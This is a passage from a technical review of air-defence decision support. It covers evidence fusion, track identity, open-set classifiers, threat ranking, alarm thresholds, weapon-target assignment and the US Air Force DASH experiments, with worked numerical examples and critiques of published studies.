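Farrell, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), uses a variant called the transferable belief model, which keeps the conflict as a separate quantity. It represents the possibility that the right answer is not on the list. In an invented case, emitter and motion evidence together assign 0.8 to "hostile" and leave 0.2 undecided. A matching flight plan then assigns 0.7 to "not hostile" and leaves 0.3 undecided. The two methods combine them as follows:

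| Method | Hostile | Not hostile | Undecided | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster-Shafer | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.14 | Discarded |
| Transferable belief model | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The first row looks like weak evidence for "hostile". The second shows that the sources mostly contradict each other, which is a good reason to check the flight plan before acting.

Farrell supports the variant with a well-known counterexample by Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor thinks a patient's headache is 99% likely to be a migraine and 1% likely to be a stroke. A second doctor thinks it is 99% likely to be an allergy and 1% likely to be a stroke. Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer fusion both assign 100% to a stroke, which both doctors thought very unlikely. The transferable belief model assigns 0.01% to a stroke and 99.99% to something neither doctor considered.

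The absurd result depends on each doctor giving exactly zero probability to the other's main diagnosis, so the example is less damaging to Bayesian fusion than it first appears. If each doctor instead gives the other's main diagnosis 0.1%, and lowers their own by the same amount, Bayesian fusion with equal priors puts migraine and allergy at about 48% each and stroke at 5%. A designer can therefore avoid much of the problem by never entering a zero probability. The NATO process also checks for conflict before fusion. Bodenmüller describes tests that alert the operator when one source strongly favours a class that another nearly rules out, or when two sources strongly favour different classes.

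The transferable belief model can also hide the conflict it has measured when it converts beliefs into probabilities for a decision, because the formula divides by one minus the conflict. For Zadeh's patient, this gives 0.0001 / 0.0001, so the probability of a stroke is again 100%. For the aircraft with the flight plan, it gives a 61% probability of "hostile". The operator can see the conflict only if the screen shows that figure as well as the probability. Even then, a high figure may have several causes, such as an unlisted type, a faulty sensor, deliberate deception or evidence attached to the wrong track.

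Neither form of belief fusion corrects for dependent evidence. If a missing reply justifies a belief of 0.6 in "hostile" and leaves 0.4 undecided, counting it twice raises the belief to 0.84.

### Keeping an identity when tracks cross

Farrell's method is more distinctive in how it handles uncertainty about which track a piece of evidence belongs to. For example, the software may have swapped two tracks when they crossed. Farrell criticises both of the usual responses, because marking the two tracks "unknown" discards everything learned so far, and leaving the identities alone gives each a 50% chance of being wrong.

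The APL method combines the two identities with "or". Suppose that before the crossing the first track is 90% likely to be type A and 10% likely to be type B, and the second is the reverse. Afterwards, the software assigns both tracks the same belief values: 0.09 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.82 for "A or B". Each track is equally likely to be either type, but the software still excludes all other types. If a sensor later observes the second track clearly and again finds type B 90% likely, the track's probability of being type B returns to 90%. The software can also deduce that the first track is probably type A, but that deduction fails if the tracks have crossed again or if a third aircraft was involved.

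The software must recognise when two tracks are too close to tell apart. It compares their positions and velocities, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and marks them as ambiguous when the normalised distance between them falls below 10.6. It treats them as separate again only when the distance rises above 12.6, so that they don't switch back and forth near the limit.

Imagery often arrives late, so the software also keeps a compact history of when each track was distinct. In Farrell's example, an image taken at minute 70 arrives at minute 150, after two tracks became ambiguous at minute 140. The software matches the image to the right track at minute 70, then carries the evidence forward through the ambiguity. Without that history, it could attach an old image of a warship to a ferry's track.

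The method also chooses how specific a label to report. In a trial with 754 possible object types, real evidence on maximum speed, maximum altitude and friend-or-foe status left 19 candidates. The software reported them as two broader categories with no loss of information, because the evidence did not favour any of the 19 over the others. Merging these into one category would have exceeded Farrell's 5% limit on lost information. The trial shows that the software can produce a short answer consistent with the evidence, but it did not measure how often the answer was right.

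### Adding a neural classifier

The Airbus system recognises objects in camera images with a neural network and a model-based recogniser. Both output a score for each class, which the system uses directly as a likelihood vector. Bodenmüller justifies this by noting that the output is already a probability distribution over object classes. But a likelihood is the probability of the image given the class, whereas the score, at best, estimates the probability of the class given the image.

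The score therefore already includes a prior, which is each class's share of the training data. To recover something proportional to the likelihood, the software has to divide each score by that share. Suppose a classifier gives "hostile" a score of 0.8 for a track with a 10% prior. The correct result depends on how many hostile examples the training set contained:

| Hostile share of training data | Correct likelihood ratio | Correct probability | If the software uses the score directly |
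|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 80% | 31% |
| 50% | 4 | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% | 31% |

In the bottom row, the image adds no information, because the classifier would give the same score to an average training example. These invented figures also depend on the classifier being calibrated, meaning that 80% of the objects it scores at 0.8 are hostile. Calibration may fail when conditions change.

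A simpler approach is to treat the classifier like any other source under the NATO standard. Testers measure how often it declares "fighter" for real fighters and for airliners. If the rates are 90% and 5%, the declaration has a likelihood ratio of 18. The software then cannot distinguish a confident declaration from a marginal one, but the ratio is measured and does not depend on the mix of aircraft in the training data.

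Combining a classifier with other sources can also count evidence twice, as when a network takes a track's speed as an input and the software multiplies the network's output by a separate ratio for speed. This double counting is harder to spot than two reports of one missing reply, because the network's output does not show which inputs affected it.

Some ground-surveillance radars report a single class with a probability, and Bodenmüller describes spreading the remaining probability equally over all the other classes. If a radar reports "wheeled vehicle" at 70%, "tracked vehicle" and "ship" get the same small share, although a tracked vehicle is much more likely than a ship to be mistaken for a wheeled one.

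### Types the classifier has never seen

An aircraft of an unlisted type, such as a new drone, can still appear on the screen as a listed type with a high score, partly because of softmax, the usual last step in a neural network. Softmax turns raw scores into percentages using only the differences between them. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 2 give the first class 91%, and so do raw scores of −5, −8 and −8. Low raw scores for every class may be a sign that the object resembles none of them, but softmax discards that information.

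Adding an "other" class helps only a little. Bodenmüller's list of air platforms ends with "other air target", but the software still needs a likelihood for that class, and nobody can measure how a sensor responds to aircraft nobody has observed yet.

The alternative is usually called open-set recognition. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines the goal as naming known classes correctly while assigning every object from an unseen class to "unknown". A system that labelled every object "unknown" would meet the second requirement, so a fair test has to measure both.

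One approach measures how far an object lies from the known classes. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) applies it to drones' radio signals. A neural network turns each signal into a list of numbers, and the software calculates the distance from that list to the centre of each known class. It labels the signal "unknown" if the distance to the nearest class is more than three standard deviations above the average distance for that class's training examples. If the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, for example, the limit is 3.5.

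This works much like the gate in tracking and has a similar weakness. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the limit wrongly rejects only about one known drone in 700. But the limit is based only on known drones, so it can't be used to predict how many unknown drones will fall inside it. A new drone that uses the same radio as a known one might pass every time.

Other methods build the "unknown" answer into the classifier. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) traces these methods from early statistical models of each class's extreme examples to OpenMax, which adjusts a neural network's outputs to allow for an unknown class, and to programs that generate synthetic unknowns for training. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) describes a method that learns a boundary around the known drones from their radar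 returns, including the small frequency shifts that moving parts cause, and sorts the objects it rejects into groups. Grouping could be valuable in combat because staff would learn that five unknown tracks are probably the same new type.

*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) is the closest recent test to military aircraft identification. It uses radar range profiles, a kind of one-dimensional outline of an object. The researchers simulated twelve aircraft classes under jamming and treated nine as known and three as unknown. With OpenMax applied to its features, their network outperformed the competing designs. This is useful evidence that a network trained to cope with jamming can also help to reject unfamiliar aircraft. However, the aircraft were simulated, and the researchers chose the three unknowns in a fixed order, so a different three might have been harder to reject.

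Rejection limits may also fail when the receiver changes. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) deals with recognising individual transmitters by small flaws in their signals. It notes that researchers have tested most open-set methods only on the receiver used in training, or under slight changes. A different receiver shifts both the boundaries of the known classes and the confidence values used for rejection. A limit set on one ship's receiver could therefore reject known transmitters or accept unknown ones when used on another ship's receiver.

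An "unknown" answer still has to enter the identity calculation, and the cautious choice is to give it a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability unchanged. Staff might argue for a higher ratio if the opponent is known to be fielding new aircraft, since nearly all airliners are in the training data. But rare civil aircraft, such as firefighting planes and old military jets in private hands, will also come out as "unknown", and a high ratio would raise the calculated probability that they are hostile.

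## Ranking tracks by priority

The evidence so far gives the unknown aircraft a 69% probability of being hostile. A battle manager with forty tracks on the screen can't decide from that figure alone whether to look at this one first. Threat evaluation estimates how likely a track is to cause harm, how soon, and how much. Priority classification turns that estimate into a rank. Researchers have published many ways to calculate the rank, but few had a reliable record of which past tracks were real threats, so their accuracy figures mostly measure agreement with earlier rules or opinions.

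### Capability, intent and opportunity

Threat evaluation usually considers two criteria, capability and intent, according to Roux and van Vuuren's (2007) review of ground-based air defence, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*. Capability is the ability to do damage, which depends on the object's weapons and sensors and on how many others are with it. It is fairly easy to assess once the object's type is known. Intent is the will to do damage, which staff have to infer from signs such as course, height, use of a fire-control radar or attempts to avoid detection. Roux and van Vuuren describe this judgement as often very subjective. The evidence may also be spread over a wide area and a long time, and nobody has a good model of how an individual mind produces behaviour.

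Many writers add a third criterion, opportunity or proximity, which is whether the object is in a position to do the damage. A bomber parked 2,000 km away has the capability and perhaps the intent, but not yet the opportunity. The terms vary, however. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) uses "opportunity" for an index that combines capability and intent.

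Software can calculate much of the opportunity from a track's position and velocity. The closest point of approach is the point at which the object will pass nearest to a defended asset if it holds its course. Suppose the unknown aircraft is 40 km from the ship, flies at 250 metres per second and is heading 10° to one side of it:

distance at closest approach = 40 × sin 10° = 6.9 km

time to closest approach = 40 × cos 10° / 0.25 = 158 seconds

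Both figures assume constant course and speed. Naeem and colleagues call the constant-speed assumption "quite unrealistic" and recalculate the velocity along each axis as the track develops. Their method can detect a manoeuvre only after it has begun.

Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, counted the inputs used in 56 earlier studies:

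| Input | Studies using it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 49 | Opportunity |
| Speed | 48 | Time available, and some evidence of type |
| Altitude | 38 | Evidence of type and intent |
| Direction or dive angle | 29 | Evidence of intent |
| Type | 27 | Capability |
| Friend-or-foe status | 17 | Identity |
| Closest approach and related measures | 13 | Opportunity |
| Time to reach the target | 5 | Urgency |

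The most common inputs are those a radar measures most easily, which are not necessarily the most informative. No sensor can measure the value of the defended asset, so commanders have to set it. A warship defending itself has one asset to consider, but a ground-based system may guard several that are far apart, so the same aircraft can seriously threaten an airfield and pose no threat to a bridge.

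In the scheme Roux and van Vuuren describe, threat evaluation receives only tracks that earlier steps have classed as hostile or unknown. This keeps airliners out of the ranking, but it also excludes any enemy aircraft mislabeled as neutral.

### Rules and weighted scores

The simplest rankers apply written rules to a few measured values. For example, a rule might give high priority to any unknown aircraft that is within 20 km and closing. An operator can read the rule that produced a rank. The method fails at its thresholds, where an aircraft at 19.9 km gets high priority and one at 20.1 km gets medium, even if the radar cannot reliably tell those distances apart.

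A weighted score removes the sharp boundary. The software scales each input from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. In a hypothetical system, closeness has a weight of 0.5, speed 0.2 and hostile identity 0.3. An airliner directly overhead, with values of 1, 0.6 and 0, scores 0.62. A known enemy bomber farther away, with values of 0.3, 0.6 and 1, scores 0.57. The airliner ranks higher because addition lets a high value on one input make up for a zero on another. Designers can avoid this by screening out civil tracks first, or by multiplying the inputs so that a zero on any of them gives a score of zero.

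The weights usually come from experts. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the criteria two at a time and state how many times more important one is than the other. Sahni and Das (2026), in *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process*, use six criteria, which require 15 comparisons. In one of these, lethality is nine times as important as speed. But they estimated the final weights from the output of a separate set of expert rules, and got 0.130 for lethality, 0.148 for speed and less than 0.01 for intent.

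Sahni and Das then rank nine kinds of target by their distance from an imaginary best case and worst case. Under the expert rules, a single fighter is a high threat and a tactical ballistic missile is a medium one. But the final ranking puts the missile first and the fighter eighth, below a miscellaneous category rated low under the same rules. Putting the missile first may be sensible, but the fighter's position is harder to defend. Sahni and Das report satisfactory test performance but give no figure that could show which stage is wrong.

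### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic keeps readable rules but lets an input belong partly to several categories. Suppose an aircraft's range is 0.7 "close" and 0.3 "medium", and its speed is 0.6 "fast" and 0.4 "medium". The software multiplies these degrees to find how strongly each rule applies, then takes a weighted average of the rules' outputs:

| Range | Speed | Threat under the rule | Strength | Contribution |
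|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Fast | High (1.0) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Close | Medium | Medium (0.5) | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Medium | Fast | Medium (0.5) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Medium | Medium | Low (0) | 0.12 | 0 |

The threat value is 0.65. If the aircraft comes slightly nearer and its range becomes 0.75 "close", the value rises only to 0.675, so small measurement errors no longer cause large jumps.

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. Six inputs with three categories each allow 729 combinations, and a seventh raises that to 2,187. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) describes an air defence system whose rules are numbered up to 1,215. Sahni and Das used rules from this system. Its designers wrote a small set, including the two extremes, and had the software interpolate the rest. At the extremes, it is easy to agree that a distant,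 slow surveillance aircraft is a low threat and that a close, fast, very lethal aircraft on a strike mission is a high threat. The cases in between are harder to judge, and the software filled in most of those.

The same system includes a "conflict level" that users set from 0 (peace) to 1 (full-scale war). The level affects how strongly a track belongs to each category of intent, so an aircraft's rank can change when someone at headquarters adjusts it.

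A fuzzy threat value is not a probability. A value of 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of such aircraft attack, so staff cannot multiply it by an asset's value to find the expected loss.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network draws the factors as linked boxes, each with a table of conditional probabilities. For an invented example, suppose the network has boxes for capability, intent and attack. The chance of an attack is 90% if the aircraft has both capability and intent, 5% with capability alone, 20% with intent alone and 1% with neither. If the aircraft has an 80% chance of being capable and, independently, a 69% chance of hostile intent, the network adds up the four cases:

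0.8 × 0.69 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.31 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.69 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.31 × 0.01 = 0.54

If a sensor then shows that the aircraft is certainly capable, the probability rises to 64%. The network can calculate a probability with or without that observation, which is useful because combat data usually has gaps. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, chose a network for air defence partly because it could handle imperfect observations. A network can also represent dependent evidence. If its designers add a box for "broken transponder", two missing replies no longer count as two separate signs of hostility.

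All of this depends on the network's tables. A box with five yes-or-no inputs needs 32 rows, and Taşdemir and Atan point out that real data for such models is scarce and often secret. Experts then have to supply numbers such as the 20% above, and the output doesn't show which numbers were guesses. Someone also has to specify how intent causes behaviour, a relation Roux and van Vuuren consider extremely difficult to model.

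An evidential network relaxes the first requirement by using Dempster-Shafer beliefs instead of exact probabilities. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, reviewed one for ranking threats at sea, using software that researchers had previously applied only to air threats. DST Group proposed that operators consider the network's ranking alongside their own.

### Learned classifiers and rankers

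Learned methods can produce a rank in three ways. With a classifier, the software sorts the tracks by class or by score. A regression model outputs a threat value directly. A ranker learns from pairs of tracks in which the training data puts one above the other. It gives each track a score *s*, and a common formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that track *i* should rank above track *j*:

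*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a *p* of 73%. Training adjusts the parameters to make *p* high for the pairs in the data. The scores indicate only order, so a track with a score of 2 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with a score of 1.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) combines a classifier with hand-written features. Three trained models estimate an aircraft's type from one-second samples of its motion and radar reflection. A decision tree then combines the type with three measures of geometry, such as the share of the second the aircraft spent closing in, to predict intent. The system identified the correct type 88% of the time and the correct intent label 93%.

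Learned methods often fail when the training examples differ from real traffic. Bhutia and colleagues had no public data, so they simulated 500 trajectories for each of eight types. Their simulated airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres per second. Real airliners cruise at more than twice that speed, which is within the simulation's range for fighters. The test trajectories came from the same simulation, so the 88% result does not measure how well the method would work on real traffic.

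### The label problem

Developers have to train a ranker on a substitute for intent, because there is seldom a record of what each past aircraft was going to do. A radar log may show that an aircraft turned back when fighters approached, but it does not record whether the pilot was planning an attack or was a lost civilian.

Bhutia and colleagues used rules to label aircraft. An aircraft is "hostile" if it is of a dangerous type, points at a friendly aircraft and closes in on it. An airliner that does the same is "suspicious". The decision tree's inputs are measures of type and geometry, so its task is to recover rules that its designers already had. Its 93% accuracy means that it usually recovered those rules, not that it can read intent in 93% of cases. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't model deceptive behaviour.

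Taşdemir and Atan trained a neural network on 223 target descriptions and their calculated threat scores, taken from the results tables of the 56 studies. The training label for each target is the geometric mean of the published score and a weighted score that they calculated from the inputs. They weighted each input by the number of studies that use it, which treats popularity among researchers as a measure of importance in combat. Distance, which 49 studies use, therefore counts about six times as much as intent, which 8 use.

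Taşdemir and Atan also found only 1,552 of the 5,798 input values and estimated the rest, partly from targets with similar threat scores, so some information about the labels probably reached the inputs. The network's outputs had a correlation of 0.96 with the labels in the test set, which is good evidence that it can reproduce the formula but weak evidence that it can judge threats.

Operators' past decisions are another possible source of labels, but operators disagree. Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank 20 target types by priority, and used the average and median of their widely varying answers. If half the experts put small drones near the top and half put them near the bottom, the average would place them in the middle, where no expert did. A ranker trained on one headquarters' decisions would avoid that problem but would copy the headquarters' habits, including any mistakes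 nobody noticed.

Computer security analysts face a similar problem, because they must rank far more alerts than they can investigate. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) notes that public data sets for this task rely on labels such as severity, earlier triage decisions or synthetic priorities. It adds expert priority labels for real incident queues. Similar labels would help air defence, since experts could at least judge real traffic. The labels would still be opinions, so testers should report results as agreement with experts.

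### Three tracks and time for two

A simple way to combine identity with consequences is to multiply the probability that a track is hostile by the value of what it could damage. The result is the expected loss if nobody acts and every hostile track succeeds. In this invented example, track A is the unknown aircraft near the ship:

| Track | Probability hostile | Value at risk | Score | Rank by score | Rank by probability |
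|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 10 | 6.9 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.20 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | 3 | 1 |

Ranked by score, the order is B, A, C. Track C is the most likely to be hostile but comes last, so an operator with time to review only two tracks will not see it.

The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the aim of ranking as covering as much of the expected threat as possible within the analyst's time, which supports this order. An operator with time for two tracks would cover 78% of the total score of 21.65 by choosing B and A, but 54% by choosing the two with the highest probabilities, C and A. The survey also finds that most studies report how well a system classifies individual alerts, not how well it ranks them. If A and C were hostile and B was not, a classifier could label all three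 correctly and still be a poor guide to where an operator should look first.

The argument against this order is that the score leaves a lot out. It doesn't include time, so it would be the same if C were one minute away and B were twenty. It also doesn't account for what an operator's attention can achieve. A radio call or a second sensor might settle B's uncertain identity. C is almost certainly hostile, so another look would add little, but somebody should probably respond to it. A single queue mixes tracks that need identifying with tracks that need a response, so separate queues would be reasonable.

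The values at risk matter as much as the probabilities. If staff valued C's likely target at 8 instead of 5, C's score would be 7.6 and A would drop to last. If the classifier were overconfident about B and B's real probability were 10%, B's score would be 5 and A would come first. The values are harder to check, because testers may find an error in a probability by comparing predictions with confirmed identities, but no later observation can show that a radar station should have counted as 8.

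### Thresholds and the cost of errors

Ranking puts tracks in order, but staff also need a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*. If a track's probability of being hostile is *p*, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when *p* is above

*t* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

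For the three tracks, this gives:

| Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Threshold | Tracks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | A, B and C |
| Equal | 50% | A and C |
| Four times | 80% | C |

With the highest threshold, C is the only track flagged as hostile, although it is last in the queue. The two results differ because the threshold applies the same penalty for a miss to every track, while the score uses a separate value for each. Operators need to know this to interpret a red symbol at the bottom of a priority list.

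Working backwards through the formula, a threshold of 90% implies that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone intended that. If the probabilities are calibrated, commanders can use this ratio to question a setting that would otherwise look technical. The number of false alarms will also depend on how rare hostile tracks are.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. Pointing a second radar at the aircraft uses only a few seconds of radar time, while launching a missile at an airliner can kill hundreds of people. A system therefore needs at least two thresholds, a low one for further investigation and a much higher one for recommending force.

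Responsibility for these settings is divided between commanders and designers. Commanders can reasonably decide how serious each kind of error is relative to the others, because these are judgements about lives and missions, but in practice designers make many of the choices. In the system that Naeem and colleagues describe, a track gets a full evaluation only if its initial threat index is high enough, so tracks below that threshold never get a refined score. A developer who trains or tunes a model for the highest accuracy also makes a choice, because accuracy counts a missed bomber and an airliner wrongly classed as a threat as equal errors.

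Workload sets another threshold, though nobody chooses it. When an operator has time for only two tracks, the effective cut-off is the second-highest score, which is 6.9 in the example. A fourth track with a score of 8, whether from real traffic or a false report, would push A out as well. An aircraft that gets a radio call on a quiet morning may not get one on a busy afternoon, even if the evidence and the official threshold are the same.

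### Unstable ranks

A track's rank can change from one radar sweep to the next even when the aircraft does nothing unusual. If the heading estimate for the unknown aircraft varied by 3° either way, its calculated closest approach to the ship would range from 4.9 to 9.0 km. A rule that adds points for passing within 5 km could then move the aircraft up the list on one sweep and down on the next.

Many differences between scores are smaller than the error in them. In an example from Taşdemir and Atan, a bomber scores 0.73 and four other targets score between 0.59 and 0.64. The network's mean squared error in testing was 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. The bomber's lead is larger than that, but the order of the other four could easily be chance. *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023) notes that when a threat value depends only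 on motion, software can calculate the value's whole probability distribution from the uncertainty in the track. A display could use that distribution to show the four targets as tied.

Intent estimates may be particularly sensitive to noise. When Bhutia and colleagues added moderate random noise to their scaled inputs, accuracy fell from 87% to 86% for type classification and from 93% to 87% for intent. In one of their simulated encounters, a fighter's label changed from "suspicious" to "hostile" as it turned towards the friendly aircraft, and back again as it turned away. Both changes were correct under the study's rules, so a method that removed all label changes would also remove real information.

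Averaging scores over time makes ranks steadier but slower to change. Suppose the displayed score moves 30% of the way towards the latest calculated score at each update. If a track's calculated score jumps from 2 to 12 and stays there, the displayed score first passes 10 at the fifth update. With a radar that turns once every ten seconds, averaging delays the change by 40 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 10 km. Bhutia and colleagues tried carrying all earlier evidence forward with Dempster's rule, but accuracy fell to 85% because the early evidence had too much influence. Restarting the calculation whenever new evidence conflicted strongly with the old raised accuracy to 93%. The decision tree without memory had also reached 93%, though with lower confidence in its correct answers.

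A margin is a milder remedy, similar to the two limits Farrell uses for tracks that come close together. The software could require a lead of at least 2 points before moving one track above another. If B's probability varied between 0.12 and 0.20, its score would vary between 6 and 10 and keep crossing A's 6.9. With the margin, B would move ahead when it reached 8.9 and stay there unless it fell to 4.9. However, B would sometimes stay above A when A's current score was higher.

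### How inspection shapes later training data

A track's rank affects how much staff find out about it, so the ranker shapes the records they keep. If developers train the next version on those records, the old version's rankings affect what the new one can learn.

Suppose 100 small, slow drones cross an area in a month and 10 of them are hostile. The current ranker puts slow objects near the bottom, so staff inspect only 5. If those 5 are typical, staff confirm an average of 0.5 hostile drones a month. If the database records every uninspected drone as harmless, the apparent hostile rate is 0.5% instead of 10%. A ranker trained on this database would rank slow drones even lower, staff would inspect fewer of them, and the apparent rate would fall again. The database will probably still record drones that attack as hostile, but it will record uninspected drones that only observe and leave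 as harmless.

No published air defence study cited here has measured this loop, but the conditions for it exist in computer security. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026) ranks network alerts by their probability of being malicious because analysts cannot check them all. Its training data combines alerts confirmed as attacks with unlabelled alerts. Some unlabelled alerts may be attacks nobody investigated, and training that contrasts the two groups can teach a model to give those attacks low scores.

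Recording uninspected tracks as "unknown" removes the false statement from the database, but staff still have to inspect some low-ranked tracks at random to get the missing information. If they inspect one in 20, developers can count each inspected track as 20 in training, which corrects the hostile rate on average. The correction is unreliable in small samples. Five random inspections among the 100 drones have a 58% chance of finding no hostile drone, so developers would need to combine many months of records.

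Taşdemir and Atan instead include uncertainty as an input to their threat score, which rises when little is known about a target so that operators don't overlook it. This directs attention to poorly observed tracks without random checks, but it also raises the rank of any airliner with a weak radar return and no flight plan. It doesn't help when the system has plenty of data but misclassifies a track with high confidence, an error that only a random check is likely to find. Commanders will be reluctant to use one inspection in 20 for random checks during an attack. They could run these checks in quieter periods, but the traffic sampled then would differ from traffic in combat.

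## Recommending actions from ranked tracks

A priority list shows which tracks need attention first, but not what to do about them. A ship may face several threats at once with only a few interceptors, some of which suit certain threats better than others. Matching weapons to threats is an old mathematical problem, and its formula shows how an error in priority leads to a bad plan. Planning a whole course of action, including routes, refuelling and jamming, is a much less well-defined problem. The public evidence on such planning software comes mostly from a series of US Air Force experiments and from the Maven Smart System, which the US military already uses in combat.

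### Weapon-target assignment

Operations researchers have studied the weapon-target assignment problem for decades. Chen and Xu (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, cite a paper on it from 1958. The defender's aim is to minimise the total value of the threats expected to survive. In the notation of *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), this is:

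minimise Σᵢ *aᵢ* × Πⱼ (1 − *pᵢⱼ*)^*xᵢⱼ*

subject to Σᵢ *xᵢⱼ* ≤ *Dⱼ* for each weapon type *j*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *aᵢ* | Value of target *i*, which for a defender is the damage it could do |
| *pᵢⱼ* | Probability that one weapon of type *j* hits target *i* |
| *xᵢⱼ* | Number of weapons of type *j* used against target *i*, always a whole number |
| *Dⱼ* | Number of weapons of type *j* available |
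| Σ, Π | Add up, multiply together |

One weapon misses with probability 1 − *p*. If misses are independent, the chance that every weapon sent at a target misses is the product of these probabilities. The software multiplies that chance by the target's value to get the value expected to survive, then adds up the results for all targets.

Suppose three missiles, all confirmed hostile, have values of 10, 6 and 4. The defenders have four identical interceptors, each with a 70% chance of a hit. The first interceptor sent at a missile removes an expected 70% of its value, the second 21% and the third about 6%. Because the interceptors are identical, the best plan is to send each one where it removes the most expected value. The first three go to missiles 1, 2 and 3, where they remove 7, 4.2 and 2.8. The fourth goes to missile 1 again and removes 2.1. An expected 3.9 of the original 20 survives.

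Now suppose an earlier step gets the value of missile 1 wrong:

| Value the software uses for missile 1 | Interceptors sent at missiles 1, 2 and 3 | Surviving value by its own calculation | Real surviving value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 2, 1, 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 (ten times too low) | 0, 2, 2 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 (ten times too high) | 3, 1, 0 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

Underrating the most dangerous missile nearly triples the real expected loss, because nobody fires at it. The software still rates the resulting plan as better than the correct one. Overrating that missile by the same factor does less harm, though nobody then fires at missile 3.

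Small errors in the values often don't change the plan. Any value for missile 1 between 6 and 44 gives the correct plan, because interceptors come only in whole numbers. But missile 1 ranks first in both the top and bottom rows, and the plans still differ, so ranking the missiles correctly doesn't guarantee the correct plan. A learned ranker whose scores indicate only order can't supply the values this formula needs.

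The formula also depends on the accuracy of the tracks. If the stated position of missile 1 is a kilometre off, both interceptors may miss for the same reason. The missile's chance of surviving is then well above the 9% calculated by assuming that the interceptors miss independently.

Another problem arises when the values include doubt about identity. In the earlier ranking example, track B came first with a score of 10, from a 20% chance of being hostile and a value at risk of 50. If the software used that score as *a*, the formula would assign an interceptor to B first, because it has no term for the harm of shooting down something harmless. If that harm is *H*, firing at B is worthwhile only if 0.2 × 50 is greater than 0.8 × *H*, so *H* must be below 12.5, a quarter of the value at risk. Few commanders would put the harm of shooting down an airliner full of people that low. Before assigning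 weapons, a system should therefore exclude any track that has not passed the identification threshold for using force.

When weapons differ, choosing the best one for each target in turn can give a worse result than assigning them together. Suppose two targets are worth 10 points each. Aircraft X has a 90% chance of destroying the first and an 80% chance of destroying the second, while aircraft Y has chances of 80% and 20%. Software that considers the first target alone sends X to it and leaves Y for the second, so the expected surviving target value is 9 points. Sending Y to the first and X to the second reduces this to 4.

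Finding the best joint plan is hard when there are many weapons and targets. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) cites a proof by Lloyd and Witsenhausen that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows. Practical cases may still be manageable. Chen and Xu cite a 2025 paper by Bertsimas and Paskov that, according to its title, solves large cases "in seconds". Its method is mathematical optimisation, not machine learning, so a learned planner should have to outperform it.

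Real plans also have more than one aim. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models* adds the cost of the weapons used as a second objective, so the software produces a range of plans and a person chooses how much protection to give up to save ammunition. Timing also affects how much ammunition is used. Two interceptors fired together at one missile use two rounds. If the crew can wait to see whether the first one hits, they need the second only 30% of the time and use 1.3 rounds on average. But the missile may be too close for them to wait, or they may wrongly believe that the first shot hit.

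### The first two DASH experiments

A course of action includes much more than a choice of weapon. A bomber may have several possible approaches, each with its own risks and need for tankers, jamming and reconnaissance. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026), of the US Army Cyber Institute, points out that current command systems have no built-in simulation for commanders to explore such options during live operations. He is developing a tool to provide it, and in early experiments he found practical constraints as well as benefits.

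The US Air Force has run the best-known public trials, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, which lasts about two weeks, software teams from industry and the military write tools for part of the battle manager's job, and serving personnel use them in simulated combat. In 2026 the Air Force added a version called MASH, which links several tools.

| Experiment | Task | Speed reported | Quality reported |
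|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Finding responses to battlefield problems | Seven times as fast | Errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing the best weapon for a target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | Errors similar to people's; some options not viable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generating courses of action | Under a minute, against 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best system, 48% for people |
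| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked tasks | One officer's estimate of five or six times the output | No figure |
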